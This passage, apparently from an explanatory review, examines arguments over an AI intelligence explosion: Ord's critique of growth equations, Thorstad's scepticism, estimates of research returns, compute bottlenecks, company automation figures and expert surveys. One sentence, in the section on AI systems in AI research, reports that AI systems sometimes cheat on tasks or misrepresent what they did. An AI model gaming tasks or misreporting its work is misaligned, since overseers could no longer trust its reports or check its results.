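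Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum, and that an explosion would therefore go through several phases. Suppose each round doubles A, the first round takes twelve months, and each later round takes 20% less time than the last. Without a minimum, A would diverge after exactly five years. If no round can take less than a month, A grows just as it would without a minimum for the first 56 months, rising 4,096-fold, and then doubles every month. It reaches 65,536 times its starting value at five years and about 268 million times a year later. Growth is faster than exponential while the rounds get shorter, and exponential after that. If A has a ceiling, it eventually levels off.

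The modellers Ord criticises can accept much of this. Ord says that when Davidson, one of those modellers, and Daniel Eth considered AI systems that shorten their own training, they didn't suggest that such improvements could continue indefinitely. Li and colleagues report that another group, Chan and colleagues, reads "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where the model breaks down. On this reading, the power-law equation is an approximation for the years when rounds are getting shorter, and in the example it would work very well for a 4,096-fold gain. Ord's objection applies more strongly to anyone who uses r alone to predict how the explosion continues after that.

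Ord also argues that a rising growth rate, which many people would take as a sign of divergence, doesn't establish it. If A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow only as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than exponential but always finite. In general, we can't use A's behaviour over a limited range to tell whether it will diverge, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. Ord still counts an r above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, but he thinks we should also look at how far and how quickly the generation time can fall. He suggests requiring AI companies to report it.

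### Choosing a scale for intelligence

All of these equations need a number for A, and different scales can give different results for the same machines. In Ord's example, chess players' Elo ratings depend on the odds that one will beat another, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Suppose a program gains 50 points every year. Its progress is linear in points, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by a third each year and tenfold every eight years, so its progress is exponential in odds. In the power-law equation, r is therefore 0 if A is measured in points and 1 if A is measured in odds.

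Chalmers had conceded that rescaling can make his argument fail. Ord shows that divergence is more robust. If A passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm of a number grows without limit whenever the number does. The same is true of squares, square roots and many other rescalings. If r is 1.2 for A, it is 1.1 for the square of A and 1.4 for its square root, but all three diverge on the same date. An estimate of r therefore means little without its scale, although changes like these never move r from one side of 1 to the other.

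This robustness has limits, because some scales have a maximum. Suppose a machine completes 90% of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a year. Its average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, reaches 20 in year five and 100 in year nine, and becomes infinite in year ten. The infinite value means only that the machine has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind, and it may be no better at anything else. Ord compares this to the apparent singularity at the edge of a black hole, which physicists eventually traced to their choice of coordinates.

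He raises the same concern about time horizons. The research organisation METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Unlimited efficiency might not produce general superintelligence either, since current training methods work best where a program can check the answers.

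### What a divergence tells us

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a diverging curve to two thousand years of population data. The curve implied that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, now about a month away. It stopped fitting around 1970, when growth slowed for reasons the equation left out. The equation had described a real acceleration over a very long period, and its divergence correctly implied that the pattern could not last beyond 2026. But it could not be used to predict what would end the pattern, or how long before 2026 it would end.

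The same is true of an equation for AI. If it fits so far and diverges in year ten, something will have to change before then. How high A gets depends on when the change comes. In the table for the power-law equation, if the rule with r = 1.2 fails in year five, A has reached 32, less than three times what exponential growth would have produced. If the rule lasts until year nine, A has reached 100,000. We can't predict which will happen without knowing the limits, which aren't in the equation. Ord lists several possible limits, including poor training data and the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. Any of these might stop an explosion well below the highest possible intelligence.

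The date is also less certain than the equation suggests. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random times. With their illustrative settings, the smooth equation diverges after 16.65 months. If each idea improves the software by 1%, there is a 90% chance that the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each idea doubles the software's quality, the range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months. They stress that these are not forecasts.

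They also calculate how soon an observer could distinguish an explosion from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. They assume that the observer sees every idea and knows how fast ideas would arrive in each case. When each idea adds 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, and by then about ten months remain on average. When each idea is a doubling, nine are enough, but fewer than two months remain. Real observers know much less, so they would probably need longer.

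AI progress could still be fast or dangerous without a divergence. Ord thinks that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to Rob Wiblin's summary of an interview recorded in July 2026. But he warns in his paper that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond.

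## Measurements and surveys that bear on the growth assumptions

Whether a growth equation predicts an explosion depends on how hard each improvement is to find and how much it helps with the next one. Researchers have tried to measure both, using the history of other technologies, the records of AI companies, and the work that AI systems already do on their successors. Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis mainly from the historical evidence.

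### Why growth might slow down

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would grow fast enough, for long enough, to produce a singularity:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program as much as they like, but not the last tenth, the program will run at most ten times as fast.
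- Physical resources and physical laws get in the way. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad thinks artificial researchers would face the same decline, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

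His main example is Moore's law. He cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept up the doublings only by putting in far more labour and money. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 in that period, so each took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before.

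This is a clear case of diminishing returns, but it would not have prevented an explosion if the researchers had been programs running on the new chips. If each doubling of the chips had then raised research effort by more than 14%, each doubling would have taken less time than the one before. If each doubling of the chips had doubled the research effort, and twice the effort halved the time, each would have taken about 43% less time than the last.

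Moore's law therefore counts against an explosion mainly when combined with Thorstad's claim that extra computing power adds little to intelligence. He supports that claim with work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reserves. In all five, people used exponentially more computing power over time and got only linear gains in performance.

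The result depends partly on how we measure performance, since a linear rise in chess ratings means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chaos also limits weather forecasts, no matter how clever the forecaster is. Neither example shows that a research program with ten times the computing power would do only slightly more research.

Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity hypothesis to find a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. One candidate is METR's time horizon, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the best AI systems could complete only seconds-long tasks in AI research in 2023, and can now complete tasks that take human experts hours to days. This growth answers part of Thorstad's challenge. But companies also spent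 much more on computing over those years, so the trend doesn't show that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. A longer task also isn't necessarily a proportionately harder one.

### What Chalmers and Bostrom leave unsupported

Thorstad has two objections to Chalmers's use of Turing as evidence for the proportionality thesis. One is that the example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas or run into a bottleneck. Sceptics can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall.

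Chalmers also switches between intelligence and design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The example doesn't fit even if we consider only design ability, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. The thesis needs a case in which a better designer produces something that is itself a better designer.

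Bostrom suggests several reasons why recalcitrance, a system's resistance to improvement, might stay low. Engineers could simplify a working brain emulation, train a system on a larger library, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think the improvements would continue all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight about software might be enough, or that a system might pass a threshold after which it drives its own improvement. Thorstad replies that these last two suggestions only restate the hope of an intelligence explosion.

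The mathematical version of Bostrom's argument depends on recalcitrance falling as intelligence rises. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18. We get the same figures by assuming that a team of engineers works at a constant rate that would by itself double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and that the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, initially matching the team's effort. In the table, only recalcitrance varies, while the starting speed and the assumptions about effort stay the same.

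| As intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Doubles | 15 months | About 2,100 years |

Bostrom chose the first row because he assumed that systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad objects that capacity isn't intelligence and that effort wasn't constant, since the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold. He is right about the effort, which removes Bostrom's reason for choosing the first row but doesn't show that AI software belongs in either of the other rows.

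### Explosive growth with diminishing returns

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu respond to the point that ideas get harder to find. They argue that growth becomes explosive in standard models once AI can replace human labour, even though these models already assume diminishing returns to research, because the economy can then add workers by reinvesting its output.

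Suppose machines do all the work, doubling the machines doubles output if technology stays the same, and ideas are so hard to find that doubling research effort improves technology by only 10%. When the economy doubles its machines, output then rises 2.2-fold. Each machine yields 10% more to reinvest, so each doubling takes about 9% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, infinitely many doublings fit into 110 years.

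The argument also holds if returns in production are somewhat weaker. If twice as many machines produced only 90% more with the same technology, the better technology would still raise total output 2.09-fold. If they produced only 80% more, total output would rise 1.98-fold, and growth would slow down. Explosive growth can also start slowly. In the example with the 110-year limit, the economy takes about 94 years to grow a millionfold.

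Thorstad can accept much of this, because he treats diminishing returns as one of five reasons for caution, not as proof that explosive growth is impossible. He also separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker claims about the economy, which he considers contentious but worth serious discussion. The distinction is fair, since a world with billions of machine workers of ordinary ability could have explosive economic growth without any superintelligence. Still, Erdil and Besiroglu show that critics can't reject an explosion just by pointing out that ideas are getting harder to find. They also have to say how fast ideas are getting harder to find and how fast the number of researchers could grow.

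Some defenders have responded to Thorstad by narrowing the claim. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but describes it as credible that recursive self-improvement could change the abilities of AI models within a short time in ways that matter for safety. *Rebooting the singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. Unlike the first paper, it also defends the strong version, using estimates of how hard AI research is.

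### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers estimate these returns by comparing the effort that went into a type of software with how much the software improved. In Jones's model, if effort and efficiency both grow steadily, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort equals λ/β, which some authors call r. This ratio has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate once AI takes over the research.

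A modest error in measuring research effort is enough to turn a forecast of accelerating progress into one of slowing progress. Suppose effort grows by 30% a year and efficiency by 45%. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is 1.5, so progress would accelerate after AI took over the research. If researchers had miscounted, and effort had grown by 50% a year, the ratio would be 0.9 and progress would slow down.

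Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r in three areas of AI research, and that their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after AI had fully automated the research, and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

The central estimates are very uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with ranges that include values above and below 1. It also warns that the available measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect. The results from the three areas can't be counted as separate confirmations, because the same kind of error could affect all of them. For example, if researchers leave out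 the growth in computing power that made past discoveries possible, they will credit people with progress that depended partly on machines, and r will look too high in every area.

The published arguments also share sources. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden model how large the first jump in speed would be and how far software is from its limits. Both papers rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

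Small choices in the analysis matter because the estimates are so close to the threshold between progress that fades and progress that accelerates. After Kirk-Giannini posted a draft of *Rebooting the singularity* online, a reader checked it against its source and pointed out that a 90% confidence interval shown as starting at 0.082 should run from 0.82 to 2.42. Kirk-Giannini agreed and said he had meant to use the source's simpler estimates, which he thought less likely to contain errors from the choice of model. Even the corrected interval is consistent with both outcomes.

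The same reader also questioned an assumption that historical data can't test. The draft assumes that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers, each comparable to a human one. The reader objected that identical copies would share the same blind spots, and that science depends on people who disagree. Kirk-Giannini answered with an imaginary machine-learning researcher called Ava. If we could copy her, the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to hire weaker candidates.

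Both have a point, and the outcome depends on the size of the effect. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the exponent in the power-law equation is 1.2. But if doubling the computing power adds only about 41% to the useful research workforce, the exponent drops to 0.85 and growth is no longer explosive. The exponent stays above 1 only if each doubling adds at least 64%. Nobody can estimate that number from the history of human researchers, because they were never copies of one another.

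### Whether experiments need more computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments on computers, so millions of artificial researchers might spend their time waiting for computers to become available. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. A laboratory can make up for scarce computing power with more thinking if the elasticity is above 1, but extra thinking soon stops helping if it is below 1.

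The table shows what happens when a laboratory gets more researchers but no more computing power for experiments. It uses a standard formula that weights both inputs equally, and the two elasticities are only illustrations.

| Increase in researchers | Output if the elasticity is 2 | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000-fold | 266 times | Just under 2 times |
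| 1,000,000-fold | About 250,000 times | Just under 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline model found that the two inputs are substitutes. A second model, which accounts for the size of the most advanced AI systems, found that they are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute.

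The models disagree because it is unclear what counts as an experiment. If a company has ten times as much computing power but its best system also takes ten times as much to train, it can run ten times as many small experiments or the same number at full size. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones and might learn to do it better.

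More data of the same kind may not settle the question. Four companies over eleven years provide at most 44 yearly observations, and two of the four began work only in the 2020s. The data also stop in 2024, when people still did nearly all the research, so they can't show what a laboratory would do with a vast supply of cheap artificial labour. Such labour might economise on experiments in ways that no human team would bother to look for.

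In a summary also called *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. They expect similar gains in the future, which would let the same computers run more experiments each year and shorten the wait for each new system. Chan and colleagues are more cautious about training runs, which can take three months or longer. Companies can keep improving an existing model after its main training, but nobody knows how much this can improve it.

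Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. Models can get around this where a computer can check their answers, as in mathematics and programming, by making many attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. This partly applies to AI research, since a computer can measure whether a change makes a program train faster. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment, so AI could get better at designing AI at an accelerating rate while progress in other fields lagged far behind.

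### Tasks that only people can do

Even with plenty of computing power, AI systems may be unable to do certain parts of the research, such as judging which problems are worth pursuing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this problem, leaving aside shortages of computing power. In the model, research consists of many complementary tasks. AI systems can do some of them, and people have to do the rest. Better technology gets more research out of each computer and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

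The difference matters because efficiency alone can speed up research only so much. Suppose the number of people stays fixed, AI systems do unlimited work on every task they can handle, and the people all move to the remaining tasks. The table shows the largest possible research speedup, compared with people working alone, for two degrees of complementarity between tasks.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Ceiling if no task can make up for another | Ceiling if the elasticity is 0.5 |
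|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The 10% row of the middle column corresponds to Thorstad's example of a program whose last tenth can't be sped up. He is right that this limits the overall speed-up, but the limit can be very high if tasks can even slightly replace one another, and it rises each time AI becomes able to do another task. In this model, an explosion depends on how quickly the human share shrinks. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle trigger an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

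### AI systems in AI research today

AI companies have begun to publish figures about their own research. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that in March 2026 AI systems did 1% of its research and development work on their own, with people supervising only at a high level, and that by August the share had reached 26%. Chan and colleagues cite both figures as signs that AI is rapidly automating AI research.

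A company is well placed to collect such figures, but it also chooses what to count. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Outsiders can't easily check whether those models correctly identify work that mattered or work that a person quietly rescued.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 35% faster. The gain would be smaller if people spent some of the saved time checking the results, but it could be larger if AI took on useful work that nobody would have had time for. AI's share of code is even harder to interpret, because programmers write more code when writing it takes less effort.

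Chan and colleagues also report that an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, and that AI systems have beaten human experts on a problem in AI safety research. But they note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they did, and that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. These examples show which tasks AI can do, but give little indication of how much the whole research process has sped up.

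In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure the strength of the feedback loop. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are academic economists. They ask when AI progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power for training.

In their basic model, better algorithms affect the search for still better ones in two ways. Existing discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI systems, which help with the search. The strength of the second effect is the product of its two steps. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.4%, then a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up progress through AI by 0.8 × 0.4% = 0.32%.

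Progress is self-sustaining if the two routes add up to more than 1. In this invented example, if the direct route contributes 0.5, the total is 0.82, and growth would fade without more people or computers. If AI systems became more useful, so that the 0.4 rose to 0.7, the total would be 1.06 and growth would accelerate. The total plays the same role as r in the power-law equation, except that Cunningham and colleagues expect it to change as AI takes over more of the work or runs into a shortage.

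They then estimated the threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress becomes self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times for a 15% gain.

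On these figures, an intelligence explosion isn't under way. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been rising recently, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. They call the 9% a rough calculation and stress how uncertain the data and the model are. Engineers may misjudge how much time AI saves them, and a benchmark score can rise without making a system more useful in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues also say gains from automation haven't yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

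The estimate of 9% is compatible with the estimates of r above 1, because those apply to a future in which AI does all the research, while the 9% applies to the present, when people still do much of it. The historical studies of software also find that, without a feedback loop through AI, progress would fade if the number of researchers stayed the same. Whether it would still fade once the loop is complete depends on how much the loop adds, which nobody has yet observed.

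Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a loop could speed up one kind of ability and leave others behind. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, measured by how well it predicts text, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. That is a large and fairly definite gain, but GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and reaching its level with less computing power isn't the same as reaching a higher level. A laboratory could keep getting better at optimising AI training without its systems becoming far better than people at science, negotiation or the other abilities superintelligence is supposed to include.

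Much of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending breakdown would help show which inputs can replace one another. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures, because the most important systems are first used where outsiders can't see them.

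### What researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers can't fill this gap. According to Thorstad, the median respondent to a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100. In a survey of highly cited researchers that Müller and Bostrom published the same year, the median answers were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for 90%. The surveys roughly agree on the 50% date, but their 90% dates differ by more than four decades.

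Most of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion concerns what happens after human-level AI arrives. Someone can be sure that it will arrive by 2050 and still expect diminishing returns to stop it from improving much further. Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis is wrong, but he says that a sizeable minority of AI researchers accept it, which is more relevant here than forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

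Survey answers also depend on how the questions are worded. Grace and colleagues found that wording had a moderate effect on their results, and asking more people doesn't remove that problem. A survey of a thousand people chosen randomly from a group can usually measure the group's opinion to within about three percentage points, but it measures only opinion. If most respondents formed their views from the same few papers, their answers may contain hardly more information about the future than the papers do.

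Expertise helps less here than with most technical questions. AI researchers know a lot about training models, but forecasting an intelligence explosion also requires judgements about economics, the supply of chips and how research slows down as a field matures. None of them has seen AI systems take over a field of research completely, so they have had no chance to test their intuitions about it.

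Chan and colleagues' paper is another kind of informed opinion. Its 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They take an intelligence explosion seriously, and some have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. But people who sign a paper about a danger aren't a random sample of their field, and two of the authors, Davidson and Eth, wrote some of the work its argument relies on.
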